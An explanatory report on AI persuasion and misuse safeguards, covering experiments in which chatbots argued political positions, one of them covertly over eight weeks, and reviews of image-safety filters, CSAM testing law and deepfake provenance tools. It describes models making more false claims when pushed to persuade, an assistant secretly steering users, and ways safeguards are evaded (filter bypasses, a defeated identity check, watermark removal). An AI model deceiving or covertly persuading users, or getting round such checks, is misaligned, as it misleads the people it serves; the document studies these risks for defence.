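Unlike a fake picture, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a political statement, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation.

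The average effect was 9.4 points. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41 per cent more persuasive than 200-word messages written by the same model. One month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversations' effect remained.

The most effective instruction was to present many facts and pieces of evidence. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. It also worked better than approaches such as storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. But models that produced more claims also tended to make more mistakes. With this instruction, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5 it fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. Another language model rated the accuracy of the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional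 fact-checkers on a sample.

Other changes to the models produced a less uniform pattern:

| Change | Persuasion, points | Accurate claims, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicted would persuade best (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on conversations that had persuaded people (open models) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
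| Telling a model to invent facts | −0.7, could be chance | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that the false claims are not what persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion well, but that false ones gave no extra advantage. A model told to keep producing evidence may run out of true statements that support its case. They estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that 29.7 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0 per cent on average.

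Developers cannot prevent this by controlling only their largest models. Choosing among candidate replies raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### Chatbots against debaters and advertisements

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. The models shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had researched the topics and could win cash prizes. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made a model write as briefly and slowly as a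 human, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, reports an earlier experiment in which a chatbot and a political advertisement were almost equally persuasive. The researchers randomly assigned 5,267 people to a conversation with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds or a placebo. The chatbot typically wrote 281 words in the entire conversation, fewer than the newer models wrote in one reply. If the amount of information drives persuasion, the two results are compatible, though the studies also differed in their models, topics and countries.

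### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to discuss a topic that the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant and randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

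| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a monthly payment of $1,500, percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of the passages or chat about basic income, words | 54 per conversation | 212 |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95 per cent range from 0 to 0.069 standard deviations. The main obstacle was that the topic seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's assistant. Four in ten still never encountered it. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often, but were no more persuaded.

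The tenfold difference somewhat exaggerates the advantage of open persuasion. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade, while many in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for an argument within the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, still less than a third of the effect of one open conversation. People with recent openings may also differ from others in ways that affect the result.

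The covert group also rated their assistant as slightly more biased than people with the unmodified assistant rated theirs, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company whose assistant argued more often or more forcefully might change more minds, but it would be easier to catch. Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions, but a company could also train a model to persuade.

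### Does cheaper production matter?

Many researchers think generative AI adds little to misinformation because production was never the main constraint. People who want false stories already have plenty, and other people must see a story and take it seriously before it can influence them. In an interview on Michigan Public (2024), OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo said that operators with no credible way to reach people are "going to struggle getting it across". Kapoor and Narayanan similarly recommended focusing more on demand for misinformation than on supply. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) is subtitled "We Built Detectors for a Threat That Didn't Arrive".

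The Iranian comments, the low view counts in Canada and the field experiment by Velez and colleagues all support this argument. It applies less well to the wartime videos, because demand can appear suddenly, and anyone with something to post can then benefit.

AI seems to have made distribution itself easier for the operators behind the Iranian articles by giving them prose that foreign editors would accept. Volume does not seem to explain the articles' success, since almost 100 in about 15 months is six or seven a month, which one full-time writer could manage. Among the October cases, these articles are the best test of the argument, made by those who are more worried, that one person with a language model can write what once required an office full of people. That argument concerns production and leaves out distribution. Once a false story is in a real outlet, chatbots that search the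 web may also repeat it, as NewsGuard's audits suggest.

The evidence that personal tailoring makes arguments more persuasive is much weaker. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others with details such as age, ideology and party. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. The experiments tailored only the wording of the argument. They did not test using AI to choose whom to approach, which might help a campaign more.

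The third concern is that people will dismiss real footage as fake. In September 2025 Donald Trump said that a video of items being thrown from a White House window was AI-generated, after his team had indicated it was real, according to an Associated Press report cited in *CivicBench*. A politician can make such a claim without generating anything, so limits on what models produce would not prevent it.

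In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested such denials on more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who called a true scandal misinformation won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had seen it on video. The surveys took place before realistic video generators were widely available. As viewers learn that anyone can fake a video, politicians may find it easier to deny real ones.

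## Safeguards against sexual and violent imagery: how they work and how well they test

Software can often recognise nudity or an open wound in a picture, whereas nobody can tell from the picture alone whether its caption is true. The provider of a closed image service can therefore check a request for sexual or violent content several times before the user sees a result. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the company's own account of the model's safeguards and test results, describes such a series of checks. It was published in September 2026, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* now also lists a card for version 2.6, so some details may have changed.

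### One request through a closed service

A user who asks ChatGPT for a picture of a soldier with a bleeding leg in a field hospital might be a history teacher or someone who enjoys gore.

A prompt classifier checks the request first. In ChatGPT, a language model compares the request with OpenAI's policy, and requests that break the policy never reach the image generator. Developers building their own products can use the free classifier described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). It accepts text and pictures and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm.

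A prompt classifier saves the computation needed to generate a picture, but it has to predict what the picture would show, and the same prompt can produce both safe and unsafe pictures. Liu, Zhang and Long (2026), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, measured this using I2P, a public set of about 4,700 prompts from real users that often lead to unsafe pictures. Only 32 per cent of the pictures were unsafe, but 83 per cent of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture in ten attempts.

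The best text filters tested were right about 75 per cent of the time on the I2P prompts. This is a modest result, since passing every prompt would have been right about two-thirds of the time. Determined users get past such filters. On three sets of prompts written for that purpose, even the best text filter did only somewhat better than chance.

ChatGPT's chat model, which passes requests on to the image generator, provides another check. Developers fine-tune it on examples of requests that it should refuse. It can take the rest of the conversation into account, so it might treat the soldier differently after twenty messages about a school lesson. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports a test of these refusals with an earlier image generator. OpenAI built the automatic test from thousands of conversations in which testers had tried to get round the safeguards. With prompt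 and output blocking alone, 4.5 per cent of results were unsafe and the system wrongly refused 5.9 per cent of permitted requests. Adding the chat model's refusals reduced unsafe results to 2.9 per cent but raised wrong refusals to 14.4 per cent. These permitted requests came from attempts to break the system, so the rate of wrong refusals for ordinary users is probably lower.

If the user uploads a photograph, ChatGPT examines it together with the prompt, since a harmless picture and a harmless-looking instruction can produce an abusive edit. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse*, the company also compares files with hashes of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from its own child-safety team and from Thorn. A Thorn classifier looks for abuse material not yet on any list.

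An output classifier checks the finished picture before the user sees it. ChatGPT uses what OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, which considers the intent of the prompt as well as the content of the picture. For video, OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card describes similar checks on individual frames and on a transcript of the sound.

An output check catches harmful pictures that could not be predicted from the prompt, but it wastes the computing used to generate the pictures it blocks. Liu and colleagues therefore built a classifier that examines the partly formed picture after 10 of the typical 50 generation steps. It was right 86 per cent of the time on I2P, clearly better than the text filters.

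Finally, the provider can act against the account. OpenAI says it reports CSAM and sometimes suspends accounts for persistent misuse, although it mentions suspension only in the card's section on biological risks. Kale and colleagues note that some providers also direct people who try to generate illegal material to sources of help.

Researchers have developed ways to steer an image while it forms and to replace the text encoder with a safer one, working mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight model from 2022. OpenAI's card does not mention either method.

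### Safe Latent Diffusion: steering away from a concept

At every step, a diffusion model predicts the noise in the unfinished picture so that it can remove some of it. Stable Diffusion makes this prediction twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two predictions shows where the prompt is pulling the picture, and the software exaggerates that difference to make the result match the prompt more closely:

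*ε*<sub>guided</sub> = *ε*<sub>empty</sub> + *g*(*ε*<sub>prompt</sub> − *ε*<sub>empty</sub>)

Here *ε* is the predicted noise and *g* sets the strength of the pull. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) introduced a method, usually shortened to SLD, that adds a third prediction for a fixed text naming unsafe concepts. It then subtracts the pull of that text:

*ε*<sub>safe</sub> = *ε*<sub>empty</sub> + *g*[(*ε*<sub>prompt</sub> − *ε*<sub>empty</sub>) − *μ*(*ε*<sub>unsafe</sub> − *ε*<sub>empty</sub>)]

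The factor *μ* controls the correction. SLD calculates *μ* separately for each number in the prediction and sets it to zero where the prompt does not lead towards the unsafe concepts, so that the rest of the picture can stay unchanged.

A real prediction contains thousands of numbers, none of which stands for a single object. For illustration, suppose it had only two, one for the hospital and one for the wound, and that *g* is 5.

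| Prediction | Hospital | Wound |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| User's prompt | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe concepts | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary guidance | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| SLD, *μ* = 0.5 for the wound | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| SLD, *μ* = 1 for the wound | 1.1 | −0.4 |

With ordinary guidance, the wound's number is 0.1 + 5 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.6. With *μ* at 0.5, it is 0.1 + 5 × (0.1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.1, the same as for an empty prompt. With *μ* at 1, the model steers away from wounds, and the hospital's number still does not change.

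SLD has four standard settings, from Weak to Max. The milder ones leave more of the early steps uncorrected to preserve the picture's layout, which may be one reason they work less well. Liu and colleagues began one picture with a prompt about a girl covered in blood and switched after a single step to a prompt about a dog on grass, but the finished picture still contained blood.

### SafeCLIP: mapping unsafe prompts to safe ones

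CLIP, the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, turns a prompt into a list of numbers, and prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Safe-CLIP* (2023) describes how to fine-tune the encoder so that an unsafe prompt gets nearly the same numbers as a safe one, such as "a soldier resting in bed." The image generator does not change, but it now receives the numbers for the safe prompt and draws the soldier resting.

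The training data consists of about 169,000 groups of four: a safe picture, its caption, an unsafe caption and an unsafe picture. A language model wrote the unsafe captions by altering the safe ones, and an image generator drew the unsafe pictures. For the text encoder, training has three main aims:

- It raises the cosine between the new encoder's numbers for the unsafe caption and the original encoder's numbers for the safe caption.
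- It makes the unsafe caption match its safe picture better than it matches other safe pictures in the same batch.
- It keeps the numbers for safe captions close to what they were, so that harmless prompts still work.

In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) found that many of the pairs were poorly matched. For example, the data paired a caption about a gun on a table beside a child with one about a cake on a table beside some fruit. Their version searches all the safe captions for the closest in meaning, in this case one about a child at a table with food. It also starts with pairs that are already similar and adds harder ones later.

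SafeR-CLIP, which used better pairs, kept more of what CLIP had learned than SafeCLIP did. Across 11 collections of pictures, ordinary CLIP identified the contents correctly 74.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 60.2 per cent for SafeR-CLIP and 52.2 per cent for SafeCLIP. Fine-tuning on the safe examples alone reduced CLIP's score to 67.3 per cent, so about a third of SafeCLIP's loss was not due to the unsafe examples.

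However, this test measures recognition rather than image generation. On 1,644 harmless prompts, pictures made with SafeCLIP and SafeR-CLIP matched their prompts about equally well, with scores of 0.231 and 0.234. Yousaf and colleagues give no score for the original encoder, so their comparison does not show how much either version lost in prompt matching. In training experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, pictures made with SafeCLIP were about as good as those made with ordinary CLIP.

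### Why results for the same safeguard disagree

Yousaf and colleagues tested several safeguards on the full I2P set with Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating three pictures per prompt. They used a detector called NudeNet to check the pictures from sexual prompts and another called Q16, which detects inappropriate content more generally, to check the rest. The table gives the percentage of pictures flagged.

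| Safeguard | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts | Average of all seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 40.1 | 37.1 |
| SafeCLIP | 1.6 | 18.9 | 16.1 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 1.4 | 18.9 | 16.0 |
| SLD, Weak | 6.4 | 30.9 | 23.7 |
| SLD, Medium | 4.2 | 22.1 | 17.4 |
| SLD, Strong | 4.2 | 18.6 | 12.1 |
| SLD, Weak, with SafeR-CLIP | 2.4 | 18.1 | 13.9 |
| SLD, Strong, with SafeR-CLIP | 1.7 | 15.6 | 12.0 |

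Adding a second safeguard sometimes helps little. Combining SafeR-CLIP with weak SLD gave a better average than either alone, but combining it with strong SLD was only 0.1 points better on average than strong SLD alone, presumably because the two methods fail on many of the same prompts.

A different approach, *PromptSafe*, produced the lowest unsafe rate in another comparison. Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite 572 unsafe prompts as safe ones, then trained a "soft prompt", a set of numbers that the software adds in front of the user's prompt. The soft prompt moves the predicted noise towards the prediction for the safe version and away from the prediction for the unsafe one. A small classifier rates each prompt from 0 to 1 and scales the soft prompt accordingly, so that it has little effect on harmless requests.

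The team tested PromptSafe on sexual, violent, political and disturbing prompts from I2P, again with Stable Diffusion 1.4. On average, 2.36 per cent of its pictures were unsafe. The next-best methods were PromptGuard, an earlier soft prompt (6.22 per cent), SafeGuider (8.33 per cent) and UCE, an unlearning method (11.07 per cent). Others did much worse, including SLD at its Max setting (22.02 per cent). Without any safeguard, the rate was 38.19 per cent.

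The published percentages are consistent with about 200 pictures per category, so PromptSafe probably let through 19 unsafe pictures out of about 800, and PromptGuard 50. Much of the difference came from political pictures. PromptSafe may also have had an advantage, because the judge was the same type of safety checker that Jing and colleagues had used to select their training prompts. In a separate test, the unsafe rate rose from 6.25 to 11 per cent when an attacker could interfere directly with the classifier that scales the soft prompt.

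The safeguards only slightly reduced how well pictures matched harmless prompts. On ordinary photo captions, the match score was 26.56 without a safeguard, 26.30 with PromptSafe and 24.79 with SLD at Max. But keeping the loss small depended on careful tuning. In a test on sexual prompts, giving more weight to safety during training cut the share of unsafe pictures from 66.5 to 1 per cent but also lowered the match score from 26.3 to 20.3.

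Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a third, different ranking in *Disciplined Diffusion*. They counted exposed body parts in pictures generated from I2P's 931 nudity prompts. Their method blurs only the part of a picture that looks harmful and returns the rest, so that an attacker does not learn the filter's limit from a refusal. It removed 96.7 per cent of the exposed parts.

All three papers used I2P and Stable Diffusion 1.4, so their results for sexual content should be comparable. The table gives them as percentage reductions from the unprotected model.

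| Safeguard | Yousaf and colleagues: flagged pictures | Jing and colleagues: flagged pictures | Zhang and colleagues: exposed body parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, Weak | 74 | – | 12 |
| SLD, Medium | 83 | – | 45 |
| SLD, Strong | 83 | 23 | 71 |
| SLD, Max | – | 38 | 83 |
| SafeCLIP | 93 | – | 34 |
| SafeGen, fine-tuned against sexual images | – | 97 | 93 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, trained on filtered data | – | 33 | 48 |

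SafeCLIP removed nearly all sexual content in one paper and about a third in another, although both teams used NudeNet to detect it. The results differ partly because one team counted pictures and the other counted exposed body parts. If a safeguard turns a nude into a woman in a bikini, the picture may no longer count as sexual, but some exposed parts would still count under Zhang and colleagues' categories, which include bellies. Yousaf and colleagues had also retrained SafeCLIP themselves. Jing and colleagues used a different detector, which flagged 73 per cent of the unprotected model's sexual pictures, compared with 25 per cent for NudeNet.

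On sexual prompts, each team's own method came first or joint first. A figure such as 2.36 per cent is therefore useful for comparing methods within one paper, but not for predicting how a service would perform. SafeGen's strong results in two independent comparisons are better evidence that a safeguard works against nudity than any team's result for its own method. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is also an old model, so these tests do not show whether the methods would work as well on the generators companies sell in 2026.

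### Violence

OpenAI's card for a current service reports results by category. The company wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden images, and an automated system classified the outcomes. These are the percentages for the main ChatGPT Images 2.5 model.

| Category | Safe picture | Request or picture blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 |
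| Extremism | 84.6 | 15.4 | 0.00 |
| Self-harm | 76.6 | 22.3 | 1.13 |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 |
| All prompts | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 |

Violence appears about as well controlled as nudity in the final column, but the service blocked nearly nine in ten sexual requests, while most violent requests produced a picture that OpenAI's system classified as safe. The request for a wounded soldier, for example, might produce a bandaged one. If we leave out the pictures classified as safe, the checks stopped 99.4 per cent of the remaining sexual cases, 96 per cent of the violent ones and 78 per cent of those involving wrongdoing.

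The difference between the failure rates for sexual and violent prompts could be due to chance, since the percentages are consistent with one failure in 193 sexual prompts and three in 467 violent ones. The weakness on wrongdoing is clearer and agrees with the earlier finding that safety classifiers miss most forged documents. The zero failure rate for extremism seems to rest on only 39 prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 7 per cent. The card also does not report how often the service wrongly blocked harmless requests.

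A violent picture may be news, art or incitement, and the company running an image service cannot know where the user will put it. OpenAI says it has moved from matching pictures against a list of forbidden content towards judging what harm they would cause. That should allow more legitimate pictures, but it relies on a model to infer the user's intent, which the user can lie about.

Research methods mostly don't address the problem. SafeCLIP's training data covers 20 categories, including weapons and blood alongside brutality and cruelty. In their test set, Yousaf and colleagues count a vase of flowers as unsafe if a handgun lies next to it. An encoder trained this way could remove the rifle from a history teacher's picture of a soldier. Yousaf and colleagues' test of harmless prompts would probably not reveal this, because it covers everyday subjects such as animals, food and vehicles.

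The measurements also disagree on which category is harder to suppress. In Yousaf and colleagues' test of SafeCLIP, detectors flagged 18.9 per cent of pictures from violent prompts and 1.6 per cent of those from sexual prompts. Jing and colleagues found the reverse for SLD at its Max setting, with 11.4 per cent flagged for violence and 44.8 per cent for sexual content. They used the same safety checker for both categories, while Yousaf and colleagues used a narrow nudity detector for sexual prompts and a broad detector of inappropriate content for violent ones. The higher figure for violence in Yousaf and colleagues' test may therefore be due more to the choice of detectors than to violence being harder to suppress.

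### Children

Developers can try to keep adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children apart in the training data to stop image models from combining them. The industry consensus, which Kale and colleagues trace to a 2024 agreement led by Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human, includes removing adult sexual material from datasets before training. Developers can also avoid websites known to host CSAM, scan their data with hashes and classifiers, and test models before release. Separating the two kinds of content is hard because classifiers do not recognise sexual pictures reliably, and some material, such as medical pictures of children, does not fit clearly into either category.

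Checking whether the separation worked is harder still, because the usual test is to ask the model for the forbidden output. Kale and colleagues summarise who may do what, mainly under American law:

| | Public | AI developers | Reporting hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have access to CSAM | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Have access to hashes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on CSAM | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
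| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

There are narrow legal exceptions. For instance, a company may be allowed to convert abuse images found on its own service into lists of numbers and train a detector on those. The police can legally run the decisive test, but they may lack the money or expertise.

Developers therefore test with harmless stand-ins, such as a child wearing glasses. These tests do not show whether an output classifier would recognise real abuse material, or whether the testers' prompts resemble those of offenders. OpenAI's table of results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 has no row for sexual content involving minors, although the company says it runs several extra evaluations for high-risk categories relating to minors.

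Outsiders know equally little about the classifiers that look for new CSAM. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five on the market and argues that their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous tests. No public benchmark exists either. OpenAI has now published a model card for its own CSAM classifier.

Kale and colleagues suggest tests that stop before an image is complete. Liu and colleagues' early classifier shows that a half-formed image already contains useful information. However, they trained it with labels from finished images, and most researchers could not lawfully produce finished CSAM images.

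In November 2025 the British government proposed a legal defence for authorised testers. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister responsible, wrote that it would cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images as well as CSAM (*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025). He told the House of Lords that the measures were "vital in safeguarding the public" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

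The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but that alone did not allow testing to begin. According to a briefing by the law firm DWF, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), only certain provisions took effect on 29 June. The UK government also left the details of the defence to later regulations and wanted the power to make it a crime for authorised testers to break their safety conditions. It is still unconfirmed whether the defence is in force, so a developer could not safely assume it protects them.

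### What remains when the weights are open

Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer does not use the provider's prompt classifier, chat model, upload scanner or output classifier, and has no account for the provider to close. They can also leave out SLD and PromptSafe, which run as extra steps alongside the model, and can replace SafeCLIP with the original encoder.

Users can also undo data filtering and refusal training by fine-tuning, so Kale and colleagues want models that deteriorate when someone fine-tunes them for abuse. Existing methods usually require training on the forbidden task, which the law prohibits for child sexual abuse imagery. These methods would also have to allow harmless fine-tuning on images of children or on adult nudity while blocking the combination, which researchers have hardly explored.

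The websites that distribute open models still have some control. Platforms such as Hugging Face generally prohibit models that can generate CSAM, but enforcement varies, and hosts mostly remove models after a complaint instead of testing them before publication. Some block uploads that match a hash list of models known to be built for abuse. These lists detect only exact copies, so a slightly altered model gets through. Staff who compile the lists may also have to visit criminal forums, which exposes them to legal and psychological risks.

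Kale and colleagues recommend that hosts check a model's description and other metadata, hire enough staff to handle the volume of uploads, and agree on common rules so that a model banned from one site is not re-uploaded to another. A simple text search finds many "nudify" services, yet few companies remove them from search results or app stores.

Britain has also created an offence covering AI models optimised to create CSAM, which were legal until then, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet. The offence would give hosts a stronger reason to check what they distribute, but in August 2026 the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the section on such image generators in England and Wales as "Prospective", meaning not yet in force.

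## Safeguards against deepfakes of real people: consent checks, provenance, takedown and law

Content filters cannot detect consent, so they cannot distinguish a nude scene for which an actress licensed her face from non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of her. A provider can avoid this problem by refusing to generate any nude image of a real-looking person, but that rule blocks some lawful uses and still allows clothed deepfakes, such as a fake video of a real doctor recommending a useless pill. Other safeguards are meant to verify the person's identity and consent, record how a file was made, or remove it after publication.

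### Blocking names and checking consent

The simplest measure is to refuse requests that name a real person. OpenAI did this for public figures in DALL-E 3. Its 2025 addendum on GPT-4o's image generator describes a looser rule that let users depict adult public figures who had not opted out. An opt-out rule requires the people depicted to act, but a complete block would also stop satire, which accounted for some of the AI-generated images in the Canadian election study.

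Blocking names does little for private individuals, because an abuser can upload a photograph without naming anyone. To recognise the person, a provider would need a copy of their face to compare with the upload. YouTube began offering creators this kind of face matching in October 2025. Creators who submit an identity document and biometric data, in the form of a short video of their face, can review videos that seem to show their likeness and ask YouTube to remove them. The matching covers only videos on YouTube.

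A stricter system blocks the use of a likeness until the person has agreed. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in autumn 2025, people who wanted to appear in videos first recorded themselves, then chose who could use their likeness. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, said it had got past the app's identity check within a day by impersonating well-known people. The app's rules also allowed videos of dead historical figures, who cannot consent. OpenAI suspended depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. that October after his estate objected.

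Nudify sites mostly ask users to tick a box confirming that the person pictured consented. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports a test of ten such sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person. No site rejected the picture for its content, eight began generating a nude version without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free.

The test shows that the sites started work without any evidence of consent beyond the user's word. Because the picture did not show a real person, the test cannot prove that they would have accepted a real victim's photograph. Mantzarlis suggests letting testers use real photographs that people donate for the purpose, or giving regulators a full view of how the sites process uploads.

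### Protecting a photograph in advance

People can also alter their own photographs before posting them to make them harder to edit with AI. In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023), Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues calculated imperceptible changes that made an image model process the picture incorrectly and produce unrealistic edits. They tested this on an open-weight model and warned that the protection might not survive ordinary changes to the picture or work against later models.

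In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested similar tools meant to stop people from fine-tuning a model to copy an artist's style. Low-effort methods defeated all of them. Copying a style is a different task from undressing a photograph, but in both cases the owner has to choose the protection before posting, and an abuser can save the picture and wait for a better model. Such tools also can't protect photographs that are already online or that friends and employers post.

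### Signed records, watermarks and detectors

C2PA, the main standard for provenance metadata, appears in products as Content Credentials. A camera or image generator writes a record of what it did, calculates a hash of the picture, and signs both with a secret key. A viewer's software can check the signature and recalculate the hash. The hashes won't match if someone has changed the picture without adding a new signed entry, but the software can't check a picture whose record has been deleted.

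Provenance data is commonly deleted, often unintentionally. The Washington Post (2025) uploaded a Sora video with Content Credentials to eight large platforms, and only YouTube gave users any sign that it was artificial, in the video's description. The file had been signed successfully, but the other seven platforms failed to keep or display the information.

A watermark is part of the picture, so it does not depend on platforms preserving a record. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator to add one to everything it produced. They report that their software still identified the source more than 90 per cent of the time after they cropped away nine-tenths of the picture, with fewer than one false alarm in a million.

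Watermarks work best against careless users and accidental loss, because deliberate removal is harder to withstand. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues removed 93 to 99 per cent of the marks made by one robust watermarking method, while older attacks had removed at most 3 per cent. *Stable Signature is Unstable* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning an image generator could also remove the watermark that Fernandez and colleagues had trained into it.

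Detectors look for traces of generation in files that have no provenance record or watermark. For the test set *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) collected fakes that had circulated in 2024. On a standard measure of how well detectors separate real from fake, open-source detectors scored 50 per cent lower on this set than on older ones for video, 48 per cent lower for sound and 45 per cent lower for images. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Scores on older test sets are probably too high because those sets contain cleaner files and fakes from generators that the detectors' makers already knew.

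The table shows what usually happens to each measure in ordinary handling.

| Measure | Cropping or re-encoding | Screenshot | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name blocks and consent checks | No effect, since they act earlier | No effect | The user can leave them out |
| Protective changes to a photograph | Often weaker | Often weaker | May fail on models other than those it targets |
| Provenance metadata | No longer matches, unless the editing software signs a new entry | Lost | The user need not add it |
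| Watermark | Good ones usually survive | Good ones may survive | The user can leave it out or train it away |
| Detector | Less accurate | Less accurate | May not know the model's traces |

None of these technical marks can show whether the person depicted consented. A signed record may correctly label a nude image as AI-generated, and a detector may correctly classify as real an intimate video that a former partner leaked.

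### Whether a warning label works

A platform that knows a video is synthetic can label it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested such warnings in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In three experiments, participants watched a deepfake of someone admitting to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some first received a general warning about deepfakes or a specific warning that this video was fake. The warnings reduced the video's influence but did not remove it. Even people who said they believed the warning often still used the confession when judging the person's guilt.

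This resembles the continued influence effect, in which people keep relying on information after learning that it is false. Viewers in these experiments probably knew nothing else about the person, whereas a fake of a familiar politician would compete with years of other impressions. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a labelled deepfake as harmless.

Labelling only some AI-generated videos could make people more likely to believe the unlabelled ones, if they come to assume that a video without a label is real. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found a similar effect with news headlines. Putting fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines that had no warning.

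Victims of NCII usually want the picture removed, not labelled.

### Hash lists for victims

Victims once had to report the same picture to each platform separately. StopNCII.org, run by the British charity SWGfL, lets adults create a hash of a picture on their own device, and only the hash leaves the device. Participating companies, including Meta and TikTok, compare the hash with pictures on their services and check matches against their own rules. NCMEC runs a similar service for pictures of people under 18.

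With hash matching, victims don't have to show the picture to a stranger, but they need a copy of the file, and many know of a fake only from rumour. A perceptual hash can match a resized copy, but a new fake made from the same photograph has a new hash. The system is therefore better at stopping one picture from spreading than at stopping someone who keeps making more. It also has no effect on sites that refuse to take part.

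### The 48-hour rules

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including realistic fakes, without consent. According to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, the Act's removal rules broadly cover websites and apps that provide a forum for users' content. Within 48 hours of a valid request, these platforms must remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies, but an altered version may need a new request.

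The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal rules, and platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a request process. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that have no such process or ignore valid requests. Its guidance for companies recommends giving each request a number and sending victims updates. The agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, advises people still waiting after 48 hours. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088.

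The FTC has also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, objecting that they apparently had no process for victims to request removal. The Act's platform rules do not prohibit the tool itself, so a nudify service could in principle add a request form and keep operating. The service also could not remove a picture that a user had downloaded and sent to classmates.

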